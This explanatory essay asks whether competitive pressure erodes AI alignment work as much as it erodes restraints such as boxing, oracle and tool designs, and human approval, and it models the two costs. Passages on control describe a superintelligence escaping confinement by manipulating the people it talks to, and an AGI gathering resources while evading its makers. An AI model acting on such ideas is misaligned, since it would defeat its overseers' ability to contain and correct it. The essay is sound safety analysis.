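# Does competition erode AI alignment work as much as it erodes restraints on AI?

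## The argument that competition will loosen restraints on AI

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of its literature concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine that would match or exceed humans at a wide range of tasks. Writers on the subject have long proposed two kinds of precaution, limiting what such a system can do and shaping its goals so that it acts well without restraints. Those who favour shaping its goals have argued that rival companies and armies will eventually drop the limits, because a limited system is worth less to them. Critics answer that giving a system good goals also takes time and money, so the same rivalry should erode that work too.

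### Two kinds of precaution

A restraint is a limit that people impose on an AI system from outside. Four kinds recur in the literature:

- Isolation, often called boxing. The operator runs the system on a machine cut off from the outside world, much as a bank might try out new software on a computer with no network connection.
- Oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. A chatbot that explains what a rash might be, but cannot book the appointment, is a modest version.
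- Tool AI, which works out options and displays them for a person to use or ignore. Google Maps is the standard example.
- Human approval. The system proposes an action and waits, as when a coding assistant asks its user before it runs each command.

Unlike a tool or an oracle, an agent takes actions itself, without human approval of each step. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, quotes Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on the difference between tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would do best by some measure, such as the length of a journey. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action. On Karnofsky's account, the calculation can be identical, and a programmer can often turn one into the other by changing the last step.

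Alignment means giving a system goals and dispositions that lead it to act well without restraint. An aligned customer-service system would tell a caller about a refund he is owed even if no supervisor ever read the conversation. Early writers called the result Friendly AI. The word "alignment" has since acquired other meanings. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three concepts called alignment and warns that work advancing one can set back another. The argument about competition concerns alignment in the older sense, as defined above.

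An operator who restrains an AI gives up some of its usefulness. Alignment has a drawback too, called the alignment tax, which the Effective Altruism Forum entry *alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides this tax into three kinds. The first is that the aligned model may perform worse than the unaligned one. Leike suggests measuring this by the extra computing needed to catch up, so a model that always needs two attempts to match a rival's one has a tax of 100 percent. The second is what the developer spends on alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and wages for human feedback. The third is the delay before release. Aligning GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took the company about nine months.

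### The premises

The case for expecting competition to loosen restraints runs roughly as follows:

1. A restrained AI system is less useful to its operator than the same system without the restraint.
2. Operators compete, and a more useful system brings them money, customers or military advantage.
3. Some operators will therefore loosen or remove their restraints.
4. A single unrestrained system with dangerous goals may be enough for a disaster.
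5. Safety must therefore come from the goals of AI systems and not from restraints on them.

Premise 1 seems almost self-evident, and Gwern offers a short proof of it for tools and agents. An agent can always choose only to communicate, which makes it at least as good as a tool, and it does better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. Until it has, an operator who has to pay for its mistakes might well prefer the restrained version. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, likewise expects the fear of an expensive malfunction to hold back large, established companies. But he also thinks this caution gives startups a reason to hand control to AI, since doing so could help them overtake the incumbents.

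So premise 3 can be true even if premise 1 has many exceptions, because it requires only that *some* operators loosen restraints. It also becomes more plausible as the number of operators grows. The economist James Miller argued that when there are more AGI developers, each is more likely to take risks because it expects someone else to take them first if it doesn't.

The argument depends on premise 4 more than the premise's modest wording suggests. Without it, a few reckless operators would be a nuisance that the careful majority could live with. One reason to take the premise seriously is that an operator who removes a restraint may also give the AI resources. An AGI that escapes from its makers has to gather resources while evading them. Sotala (2018) points out in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that makers who release one voluntarily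 might put it in charge of a major corporation and its resources.

A known answer to premise 4 is that other AI systems could keep the dangerous one in check. The AI researchers J. Storrs Hall and Ben Goertzel both proposed a version of this, in which a community of AGIs of similar ability police one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reply that this helps only if the policing AGIs' own goals are compatible with human ones, so the proposal still depends on the systems' goals. That seems right, but the proposal does change the conclusion a little. If policing works, most of the powerful systems need good goals, and the world can survive a few that lack them. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that policing would always work, since one sufficiently sophisticated system might overcome the whole network.

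### Why operators would loosen

The argument predates the literature on alignment. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge held that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that banning it only ensures that someone else achieves it first. A reader commenting on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness* applied this argument to oracles, which are AIs that only give advice. He wrote that keeping humans in the loop makes an oracle a very slow way to interact with the world, and that whoever builds one will probably be overrun by robots from a competitor who followed another strategy.

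The fullest early statement is in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. Kaj Sotala was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They sorted the field's proposals into measures for society at large, external constraints on AGI and internal constraints that form part of its design. They argued that external constraints make an AGI less useful, since one that acted freely could serve its creators better, and that this makes it less likely that everyone will use them.

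Sotala and Yampolskiy made the same argument about oracles under the heading "Oracles are likely to be released", using evidence from narrow AI, the specialised systems of the time. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to vet each decision. Even an investor with a longer horizon gains from being quicker than the competition and from using a program that can take in more kinds of information. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore expected financial firms to be quick to adopt most advances toward general AI, with little room for human review.

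Sotala and Yampolskiy's other example is military. The ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had reported that the US armed forces wanted to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop" to "on the loop". An operator in the loop has to give the order before the machine may do anything lethal, while an operator on the loop watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Human Rights Watch had described defences against incoming missiles and rockets in which the operator had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that these defences are automatic rather than autonomous, because they carry out preprogrammed sequences. Still, the case shows that an approval step may give a person little control when an enemy attack leaves only seconds to decide.

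They generalise from this to any broad domain with high stakes, adversaries and a need for speed, where actors "might have little choice" but to hand control to increasingly autonomous systems if their opponents do.

Trading and missile defence are about the most favourable cases for the argument, since a delay of a second can lose the whole contest. A drug company that waits a day for a chemist to check a machine's proposal loses much less. Sotala and Yampolskiy plausibly name corporate management and fraud detection as other candidates, but they offer no comparable record for either. The examples are better evidence on whether large losses deter operators. In 2012 a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million. Sotala takes algorithmic trading to show that some companies will put their business under autonomous control despite such risks if the potential profit is large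 enough.

People might also let a system loose for reasons other than competition. Some designers may think it wrong to confine an advanced mind. Some may believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have already aligned it. Miller argued that a dying man, or a country losing a war, could rationally release an AGI that might well be dangerous, if even a small chance of rescue was better than near-certain death. These motives make loosening more likely overall, but they would also exist in a world with a single developer, so they have no bearing on the effect of competition.

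A restraint can also stop working while it remains in place. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a study of APACHE, an expert system that gave medical advice to doctors. The researchers foresaw that as doctors came to trust the system, they might act on its recommendations automatically and find its authority harder to challenge. Bureaucrats have a further motive to defer, because following the recommended procedure to the letter lets them avoid blame when things go badly. In such cases the operator never decides to drop human approval, but people approve recommendations so routinely that their approval no longer screens out bad ones.

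Sotala and Yampolskiy still listed confinement, oracles and regulation among the more promising proposals for the medium term. They favoured developing ready-made confinement software that would be easy and cheap to use, because projects are more likely to adopt a precaution that is easy to deploy, though they worried that it would give research teams a false sense of security. They objected that a cautious team's restraints do nothing to stop other people from building unsafe AGI. "In the long run," they wrote, "we will need the ability to guarantee the safety of freely acting AGIs." Sotala later told a defender of boxing in a forum discussion that strict boxing would be enough to contain an AGI, but only if everyone used it.

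### Why agents beat tools

Gwern argues for premise 1 in much more detail than the survey does, and gives two reasons why an agent will outcompete a tool.

The more familiar one is speed. As the machine does its share of the work faster, the person who approves the results accounts for more and more of the delay. Gwern adds that the person may in time stop improving the results at all. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players increasingly left the moves to the program and contributed by picking among its suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, more and more games turned on mistakes by the human partner, including clicking on the wrong square, and the human role shrank to preparing openings. If other fields follow the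 same course, human approval will eventually reduce quality as well as slow the work. Chess is unusual, though, because the program and the player have the same aim and everyone can see the result, whereas approval as a safety measure exists for situations in which the two aims might differ.

Gwern also thinks that users want AI to act for them and settle for advice. People who ask Google Maps for directions, for example, would rather get to their destination without having to drive. Gwern thinks regulation or the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but that the pressure to adopt them would remain.

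The less familiar reason is that agents learn better. A tool, in Gwern's sense, learns from whatever data its makers supply, while an agent can choose its own. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat gains little from another dog and would learn more by looking for cats. A robot arm that learns from random movements may never grip the object, so its data contain no success to learn from, whereas an arm that tries its best guess and then improves on it will learn to grip it. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength. If that pattern is general, an operator who insists on a tool gives up intelligence as well as speed.

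This second reason supports the loosening argument less firmly than it may seem to. Gwern counts many things as actions, including which part of an image a neural network attends to, how long it computes, and which examples it trains on. A human approver would want to forbid hardly any of these. AlphaGo played against itself inside a computer, and a developer could train a system that way and still release it as a tool that recommends moves. The advantage in learning is a reason to loosen restraints mainly where the system has to act on the outside world to learn, such as by running live experiments or dealing with real customers. Gwern also notes that the engineer Eric Drexler disagreed, arguing in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

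### Restraints against a far more intelligent system

A separate argument for the same conclusion does not depend on competition. According to this argument, restraints would fail against a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, no matter how determined its operators were to keep them in place.

Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out over years of subjective time. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky added that the weak point is the people the system must talk to in order to be useful, rather than the walls. People "are not secure systems", and even other humans often manipulate them.

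Yudkowsky also argued that an oracle needs goals. To give superintelligent answers, it has to choose what information to gather, how to approach a problem and how to improve its own code, which together amount to a powerful search for ways to reach a target. He said that getting a system to answer questions in the way its programmers meant, and otherwise leave the world alone, is itself a hard problem of Friendly AI, though he did not say that a safe oracle was impossible. On that view, designing a safe oracle still requires alignment work.

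Sotala and Yampolskiy found a near-consensus in the literature they surveyed that external constraints might give people more time with less advanced AGIs but are useless against truly superintelligent ones. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were a little more hopeful, and judged that an oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

The loosening argument is independent of Vinge's argument from superintelligence. A superintelligence would escape confinement even if its operator had no competitors, and operators would gain by loosening restraints even if those restraints worked perfectly. Critics who reply that competition also erodes alignment are therefore answering only the loosening argument, and don't show that a superintelligence could be confined. But the argument from superintelligence covers only systems far beyond human ability. For less capable systems,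 which restraints might hold, the case for relying on an AI's goals instead has to rest on the effects of competition.

### The unstated premise

There is a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. If competition strips every useful system of the restraints that put it at a disadvantage, then restraints will not keep people safe. To conclude that good goals will, one must also assume that the work of giving a system good goals is not subject to the competitive pressure that defeats restraints. People who make the loosening argument generally leave that premise unstated.

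Passages by Vinge and by Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that competition could also weaken constraints built into an AI. Vinge considered building rules into the machine's mind instead of confining it. He thought that any rules strict enough to be effective would leave the machine clearly less able than versions without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss what they call motivational weaknesses, such as a strong preference for short-term gains, or goals so easily satisfied that the system has little reason to seize resources. They class these design features as internal constraints, but expect an arms race to give developers a considerable incentive to loosen or remove them, just as with boxes and oracles.

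They have the same worry about one of the two designs they consider most promising in the long term. They suggest that an AGI modelled closely on the human mind might learn human values, but might also "end up outcompeted" by AGIs that are easier to modify and may or may not be safe. Their preferred design is value learning, in which the system works out what people want and adopts that as its goal. The difficulties they list for it are defining human values and the amount of computing power needed. They do not discuss what a developer would lose to its rivals while waiting for these problems to be solved.

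## The objection that alignment is a cost too

A developer that spends an extra year on alignment gives its rivals a year to overtake it. According to the symmetry objection, competition should therefore erode both alignment work and restraints, and the loosening argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Holden Karnofsky made the objection in 2012, in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints the passage. Karnofsky had suggested running AGI as a tool, and some people replied that programmers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He answered that a programmer who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed". He saw no reason to expect such a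 person to use any theory of Friendly AI that might be available, since using it "would almost certainly slow the project down greatly".

Karnofsky's reasoning is partly about character, since he expects someone reckless enough to skip one precaution to skip the other as well. People are often less consistent than that, and plenty of drivers who speed still wear a seat belt, because it doesn't slow them down. His remark about delay is therefore more important, because even a greedy programmer might use alignment if it took no extra time or effort.

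None of the four main points in Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* concerns the race between teams. He does argue that most software acts without human input, because getting human advice usually takes too much effort or adds too little. For example, computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without input from the user. These examples support the premise that restraints are a burden, but they don't show how much of a burden alignment is. And if Yudkowsky is right that even a safe oracle requires alignment work, a rushed team could easily build an unsafe one, so competition would threaten the safety of some restrained systems too.

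### The objection in terms of cost

Three quantities are enough to state the objection without any assumption about character:

- *r* is the restraint cost, the usefulness an operator loses because its system is restrained.
- *a* is the alignment tax.
- *t* is the tolerance, the largest cost of a precaution that a developer can bear without losing its place to rivals.

All three must be in the same unit, such as a percentage of what the system would be worth without precautions. Suppose a trading firm loses 30 percent of its program's profit by having a person approve each trade, and its clients would leave if it gave up more than 10 percent. Then *r* = 30 and *t* = 10, and the firm must either drop the approval step or lose its clients to firms that have dropped it.

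Now suppose that competition removes every precaution that costs more than *t* and leaves the others alone. If the loosening argument succeeds, it shows that *r* > *t*. To conclude that people should rely on goals instead of restraints, one also has to show that *a* is no greater than *t*. The full condition is

*a* ≤ *t* < *r*.

The premises about restraints support only the right-hand half of this. Showing that alignment costs less than restraint would not be enough either. If *r* = 30, *a* = 20 and *t* = 10, alignment costs a third less than restraint, but competition still removes both because both cost more than *t*.

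The left-hand half is also harder to establish than it looks. The loosening argument needs only some operators to drop their restraints, and critics can apply the same standard to alignment. Suppose ten companies are building AGI and alignment costs *a* = 5. Nine could bear a cost of 15, but the tenth is close to bankruptcy and could bear only 3, so its system ends up unaligned. Anyone who thinks a single unrestrained system could ruin everything should be just as worried about this one, unless they expect the nine aligned systems to contain it.

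### Four possible outcomes

Competition could remove both precautions, only one, or neither, depending on the three quantities. This table uses invented figures to illustrate the outcomes.

| Outcome | *r* | *a* | *t* | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 4 | 5 | 10 | A hospital's diagnostic system, where a doctor signs off on each result anyway |
| Both are eroded | 30 | 20 | 10 | A trading program in a market where seconds matter and a late release loses the clients |
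| Only restraints are eroded | 30 | 5 | 10 | The same trading program, after researchers have found a cheap way to align it |
| Only alignment is eroded | 3 | 20 | 10 | An office assistant that asks before it sends money, built by a company that can't afford a long delay |

The loosening argument supports goals over restraints only if the world resembles the third row. In the first row there is no need to choose, and in the second neither precaution helps. In the fourth, the argument favors the wrong precaution, because competition destroys the one people would be relying on.

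The first row doesn't show whether a developer can bear both costs at once, as it must if it both restrains and aligns its system. In the example the costs total 9, which is within the tolerance of 10. With *r* = 6 and *a* = 7, the developer could take either precaution on its own but not both. It would then have to choose, and it couldn't decide which to keep just from knowing that each is within the tolerance.

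A missing restraint is easy to see. A customer, an insurer or an inspector can check whether an AI asks for approval before it makes a payment, or whether the machine it runs on has a network connection. None of them can easily check how the system would behave in a situation that has never come up, so a shortfall in alignment may stay hidden until it matters. This difference explains the fourth row, which may look odd because people who worry about competition usually assume that restraints are the more fragile precaution.

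This difference in visibility can lead competition to remove alignment before a restraint, even when alignment involves the smaller loss. Suppose customers would accept a loss of 12 percent for a safeguard they can see but only 2 percent for one they have to take on trust. A visible restraint that involves an 8 percent loss would then survive, while alignment that customers can't see would be dropped even if it involved a loss of only 5 percent.

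The effect is probably limited to failures that ordinary use doesn't reveal. If an assistant insults its users or deletes their files, the users will notice within days, and its maker will have a reason to fix it. The burden of a restraint is also easy to see. Someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day knows how much the restraint slows her down, and may be the first to ask for its removal. So visibility likely protects restraints better when a regulator or a cautious buyer sets the terms than when the daily user does.

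### How large the alignment tax might be

Some of the higher estimates of *a* come from people who want more work on goals. In *Aligning adds time* (2017), Yudkowsky compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. He thinks the careful project would normally take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would then take at least three years if the careless project took two, and at least twelve if the careless project took ten.

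Yudkowsky's main evidence is the cost of reliability in other kinds of engineering. He notes that NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, and he says that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. These comparisons make a sizeable delay plausible, especially for a system that has to work the first time in conditions nobody could test in advance. But NASA had no rival about to launch a cheaper probe and take over its mission. The examples indicate what reliability costs when the buyer insists on it, but not whether a developer in a race would pay for it.

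His list of likely delays also includes several restraints, which complicates the choice between goals and restraints. The careful project might isolate its AI by keeping it off Amazon's servers, partly to avoid close contact with the internet. It might require human approval for every major event, which would limit how fast the system can work. Before deployment, the programmers might talk at length with the AI about what it expects to happen, while colleagues slow it down to inspect its reasoning. So on Yudkowsky's account, a project trying to produce good goals needs restraints along the way, and competition that removes restraints would also damage the alignment work.

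Tolerance, *t*, can also be measured in time, since a leading developer can spend roughly as long on a precaution as its lead over the next team. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* uses this kind of reasoning. It predicts that, by default, less cautious groups will race ahead of cautious ones and destroy the world. Avoiding this would require a highly safety-conscious group with a large advantage in resources, more than a year of lead time, and enough secrecy to keep its lead. Combined with Yudkowsky's estimate, this implies that the alignment tax exceeds the tolerance of any group only a few months ahead, unless the whole project is very short.

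*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) is more hopeful. It points out that a small tax is intolerable only in an efficient market. When many firms sell nearly identical products, one whose costs are 1 percent higher may lose its customers, so *t* is close to zero. A few large companies with loyal customers can survive being several percent worse. In March 2023, the essay predicted that a few fairly conservative technology companies would dominate the market for AGI, and that the race between Google and Microsoft with its partner OpenAI would soon become "a cosy and slow oligopoly". The race has not become slow since. The general point still seems right, because a developer with a strong position can bear some costs that would ruin a new entrant.

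But a high tolerance does not support choosing goals over restraints, because it protects restraints too. If *t* is 25, a developer can bear an alignment tax of 15 or, if it prefers, a restraint cost of 20. Anyone who argues that competition is weak enough for alignment work to survive has to explain why restraints would not survive as well.

The essay's other argument is that some dangerous abilities have no buyers. Nobody today would pay extra for an AI that can plan billions of years ahead, so a developer loses almost nothing by leaving that ability out. This lowers *a* directly, whatever the state of the market. The same is true of some restraints on AI, since a shop loses very little by forbidding its customer-service system to transfer money abroad. Competition doesn't threaten alignment work or restraints that are nearly free.

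### Cheaper alignment and its limits

If thorough alignment takes too much time and effort to survive a race, developers might settle for a less thorough version. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, which Joshua Fox wrote with Sotala in 2013, makes this case against the Singularity Institute's strategy. As they describe it, the institute planned to work out a complete theory of Friendly AI and then use it to build a safe AGI before anyone else did. Fox and Sotala thought that a team willing to use imperfect methods would have a decisive lead over one that insisted on pure theory.

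People at the institute had told Fox the opposite. They expected research on Friendly AI to settle basic questions about how to design an AGI, which would save its builders a great deal of effort. That would make *a* negative, and competition would then favour alignment. Fox and Sotala doubted this because even a design based on a perfect theory would need shortcuts and compromises to run on a real computer, and they saw no reason to think the institute would be ahead of anyone else at that stage.

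They suggested working on imperfect safety measures for imperfect systems, at least as a fallback. If a project has only a 10 percent chance of achieving complete safety, they would prefer a measure that would provide only 40 percent safety but has a 40 percent chance of being ready. Multiplying the figures gives the imperfect measure an overall chance of 16 percent, against 10 percent for the perfect one.

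Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the cheaper measure would have no real chance of working. He had in mind an AI that rewrites its own code perhaps a billion times. If each rewrite carries a small, independent risk of warping its goals, then its goals will almost certainly go wrong eventually. With a risk of one in a hundred million per rewrite, for example, the chance of getting through a billion rewrites unharmed is

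(1 − 10⁻⁸)^(10⁹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰,

or about one in 22,000.

That calculation applies only if the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Developers who caught and undid most of the bad rewrites would do much better. But if Yudkowsky is right, a developer cannot bring *a* below *t* by accepting a lower standard, because the result isn't really alignment. His reply is a good reason to do thorough work on goals, but it also implies that this work is harder to fit into a race.

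### Where else the objection appears

The objection appears mostly in forum posts, comments and short passages in longer critiques. Karnofsky gives it one paragraph, and Bill Hibbard, an early critic of Friendly AI, made a related criticism in 2003. Many other writers assume that competition threatens alignment but don't use this as an argument against people who prefer shaping an AI's goals to restraining it.

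In a 2020 talk summarised in the entry *alignment tax*, for example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get people to bear it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Neither would be necessary if competition did not erode alignment work.

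A developer that agrees on its own to bear a cost above *t* will, by definition, lose its place to rivals. Coordination can raise *t*, because a company that bears a 15 percent cost loses no ground if its competitors bear it too. Reducing the tax lowers *a*.

Each of these methods would also work for restraints. Companies could agree to keep a human approval step, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's proposal for cheap, ready-made confinement software is an attempt to lower *r*. So although Christiano's options are ways to protect alignment from competition, someone who thinks alignment deserves them more than restraints do needs a further argument.

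A LessWrong commenter made a much stronger claim, that alignment is "structurally impossible" under competitive pressure and will be "optimised away by default". The commenter argued that companies or states that try to align their systems will lose to competitors that don't. Others replied that the field had known about this danger since at least 2011. The commenter answered that earlier writers had called alignment difficult when they should have called it unachievable. Another reader asked whether competitors would really choose suicide to win. The commenter said that nobody has to choose it, since each step that improves a company's position in the short term can bring disaster closer.

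That last answer is good, but it doesn't prove that alignment can't survive competition. For competition to remove alignment in every case, *a* would have to exceed *t* whatever anyone did. This would be true if *t* were zero and alignment always cost something, or if no amount of research or coordination could ever close the gap. The fact that companies compete doesn't establish either condition. Companies in competitive industries pay for plenty of things that don't help them win, sometimes because a law requires their rivals to do the same.

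In an older exchange about keeping AI under control, another LessWrong commenter argued that *t* might be especially low in this case because AIs are easy to copy. A more capable but uncontrolled system could spread through the economy quickly, so even a short delay could cost a careful developer most of the new wealth. This depends on how quickly businesses would adopt the new system. If they need a year, a careful developer that is two months late may still find most of the market open.

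### Three meanings of "safety must come from goals"

How much the objection weakens the loosening argument depends on what the argument's conclusion means. The conclusion, "Safety must come from the goals of AI systems", could be a claim about necessity, a forecast or advice.

As a claim about necessity, it means that only good goals could be enough. The objection does not refute this. If *r* > *t*, restraints will fail, and the failure of alignment would not restore them. Good goals can be necessary even if competition prevents developers from achieving them. Sotala and Yampolskiy make a claim of this kind when they state that people will eventually "need the ability" to guarantee the safety of freely acting AGIs. They can accept all of the symmetry objection's points about costs and still hold this view. A way of raising *t*, such as a law that binds every developer, could undermine the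 claim, because restraints might then survive.

As a forecast, the sentence means that good goals will keep people safe once restraints have gone. The objection weakens this reading most. The forecast is true only if developers can keep doing alignment work while they compete, and if the work they can do is enough to align their systems. The loosening argument supports neither condition, and the estimates by Yudkowsky and others suggest that the first may well fail. The inference from "restraints won't last" to "so aligned AI will protect us" therefore leaves out *a*.

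Read as advice, the claim is that people should put their effort into goals. The objection weakens this advice without refuting it, because the best use of effort depends on which cost researchers could bring below *t*. Suppose *t* = 10, restraints cost *r* = 40, alignment costs *a* = 14, and a research programme could lower either cost by 5 points. Competition would currently remove both precautions. The programme could bring alignment down to 9, which is below *t*, but could only bring restraints down to 35. Working on goals is then clearly the better choice, even though the forecast that goals will provide safety is currently false.

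With *r* = 12 and *a* = 30, the same programme should go to restraints, because it would reduce their cost to 7 but would reduce the cost of alignment only to 25. In both examples *r* is greater than *t*, as in the loosening argument.

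## The reply that alignment is paid for once and restraints every day

A bank that has a clerk approve every payment its AI proposes must pay for the clerk's time as long as the rule stands, while a bank that waits six months for a better-aligned system waits once and can then let the system work alone. Defenders of the loosening argument can use this difference to answer the symmetry objection. An operator could gain by dropping a restraint on any day it is in force, so the operator must repeatedly choose to keep it. A developer that has finished its alignment work can't get the time or money back by undoing the work.

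The condition *a* ≤ *t* < *r* treats each cost as a single number, so it leaves out whether the cost recurs. According to the reply, *r* recurs and tends to grow, while the developer bears *a* only once.

### How the cost of a human check grows

Suppose an AI spends 0.9 hours on a job and a person then spends 0.1 hours checking it. Together they finish one job an hour. Without the check the AI would finish 1.11, so the check costs the operator 10 percent of its output. If the AI becomes *s* times as fast and the person does not, the share of output lost is

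*r* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*s*).

| Speed of the AI | AI's work per job | Human check | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 minutes | 6 minutes | 10% |
| 10 | 5.4 minutes | 6 minutes | 53% |
| 100 | 32 seconds | 6 minutes | 92% |

The operator has not changed the restraint, but the disadvantage it causes has grown from tolerable to ruinous. Gwern's essay makes the same point about delay in general terms.

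The example is unfavorable to restraints because it assumes the AI sits idle while the person reads. If the AI starts the next job instead, checking doesn't reduce output until the AI is nine times as fast as it was. At 100 times the original speed, the AI can finish 111 jobs an hour but the person can check only ten, so the operator loses 91 percent of the output. The operator could avoid that loss by paying a dozen checkers. It could also check only one job in ten, which would cut the loss to 10 percent at that speed. But an operator that checks a smaller and smaller share of jobs as the AI speeds up is loosening the restraint, as the loosening argument predicts.

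### Which alignment costs come only once

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into spending on development, delay before release, and lost performance. The first two fit the reply, since they end when the model goes on sale. Lost performance does not, because the operator bears it on every job, much as a restrained operator pays for the checker. Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive for companies that sell access to language models, because their customers can switch so easily. So the reply holds only if aligned models lose almost no performance in use. According to Leike, this is possible, since alignment training has sometimes even raised benchmark scores.

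*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a post for the research group AI Impacts, similarly compares aligned systems with their rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as other systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if developers can create it about as soon. Kokotajlo rated value learning, by which he meant training the most advanced AI systems to have human values, as very strong on performance and fairly strong on cost. He rated it weak on date because he expected it to be harder, and therefore slower, to get right than other methods.

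Impact regularisation, which means designing an AI to avoid large effects on the world, got nearly the opposite rating. Kokotajlo thought it would be cheap and fairly quick to achieve, but a serious handicap in some uses. An AI that advises a world leader, for example, is not much use if it can't affect anything. Impact regularisation is built into the system rather than imposed from outside, but it resembles a restraint because it is easy to introduce and then limits what the AI can do in use. These ratings are what we would expect if the reply is right, though Kokotajlo called them "mere hot takes".

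How much a delay matters depends on the kind of contest. Kokotajlo describes one future in which the world economy speeds up over several decades and AI agents gradually come to dominate it. The reply is strongest here, because a late start hardly matters and developers can take the time that value learning needs. In another future, the first system to reach a certain level improves so quickly that its owner gains control of the future. The reply fails here, because a project whose system would be twice as capable at half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses everything.

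### What a six-month delay costs

Most markets fall somewhere between these two futures, and there the cost of lateness depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the value of each developer's system grows at a yearly rate *g*, and one developer is always six months behind its rival because of alignment work. Its shortfall at any moment is

1 − 1/√(1 + *g*).

The late developer is 5 percent behind if the value of systems grows by 10 percent a year, and 29 percent behind if it doubles every year. A restraint that permanently lowers a system's value by 20 percent is therefore worse than the delay in the slower market and better in the faster one. The two losses are equal when 1 + *g* = 1/0.8², where *g* is annual growth, or about 56 percent. Above that rate, a developer that cares only about keeping up should choose the restraint.

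This weakens the claim that alignment holds a developer back only once. The developer waits six months only once, but as long as the rival keeps improving, the gap stays open and customers see it every day. The disadvantage would end only if progress stopped and the late developer caught up.

The reply looks stronger when the two examples are combined. If AI systems double in both speed and value every year, the late developer stays 29 percent behind. The developer that keeps a human check loses only 10 percent at first, but its loss passes 29 percent after just under two years, when its AI is about 3.7 times as fast as at the start. A company that can survive the first two years with a late product would therefore do better to wait and align it than to keep a human check, provided the delay never grows.

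A proportional shortfall may also be the wrong measure, because being first can bring a prize that latecomers don't share. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies competing for such a prize. In its three-company version, each month of head start raises a company's odds against a rival by about 8 percent. By Gan's formula, a company six months behind two rivals that are level with each other would have a 24 percent chance of winning instead of 33 percent, a loss of about a quarter however fast the technology is growing. Gan chose the strength of this effect to make the model reproduce an assumed speed of racing, so the figures are illustrative rather than measured.

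Alignment could also slow a developer down permanently instead of setting it back by a fixed amount. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts ordinary models of research and development, which treat safety testing as a fixed cost or a temporary delay, with a race to AGI, in which safety work takes computing power and time away from development. If this lowers a developer's growth from 100 percent a year to 80, it is 10 percent behind after one year, which is much less than 29 percent. After four years it is 34 percent behind, and the gap keeps widening.

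### Whether the work is ever finished

Developers keep releasing new models, and each one needs its own alignment training. Leike describes this process for the language models of the time. His team collected prompts and demonstrations, trained the model to imitate them, collected human comparisons of its answers, trained a second model to predict those comparisons, and used its predictions to train the first model further. People then evaluated the result. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, but OpenAI could later reuse enough data and code to produce "a pretty good model" within three months.

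That is a large saving, and in a market that doubles every year it would cut the shortfall from 41 percent to 16. But Leike warns against extrapolating it, because at some point more capable models can't be aligned with the same techniques. For example, once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need other AI systems to help judge it, and the infrastructure for that was still under development when he wrote.

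Leike's essay allows for two futures. In one, developers have to do some alignment work for each new generation of AI. In the other, somebody finds an "indefinitely scalable solution", a method that keeps working however capable the systems become. Only the second would make the reply literally true. Nobody has found such a solution, and Leike notes that today's systems don't need one, so a company with a product to release has little commercial reason to look for it.

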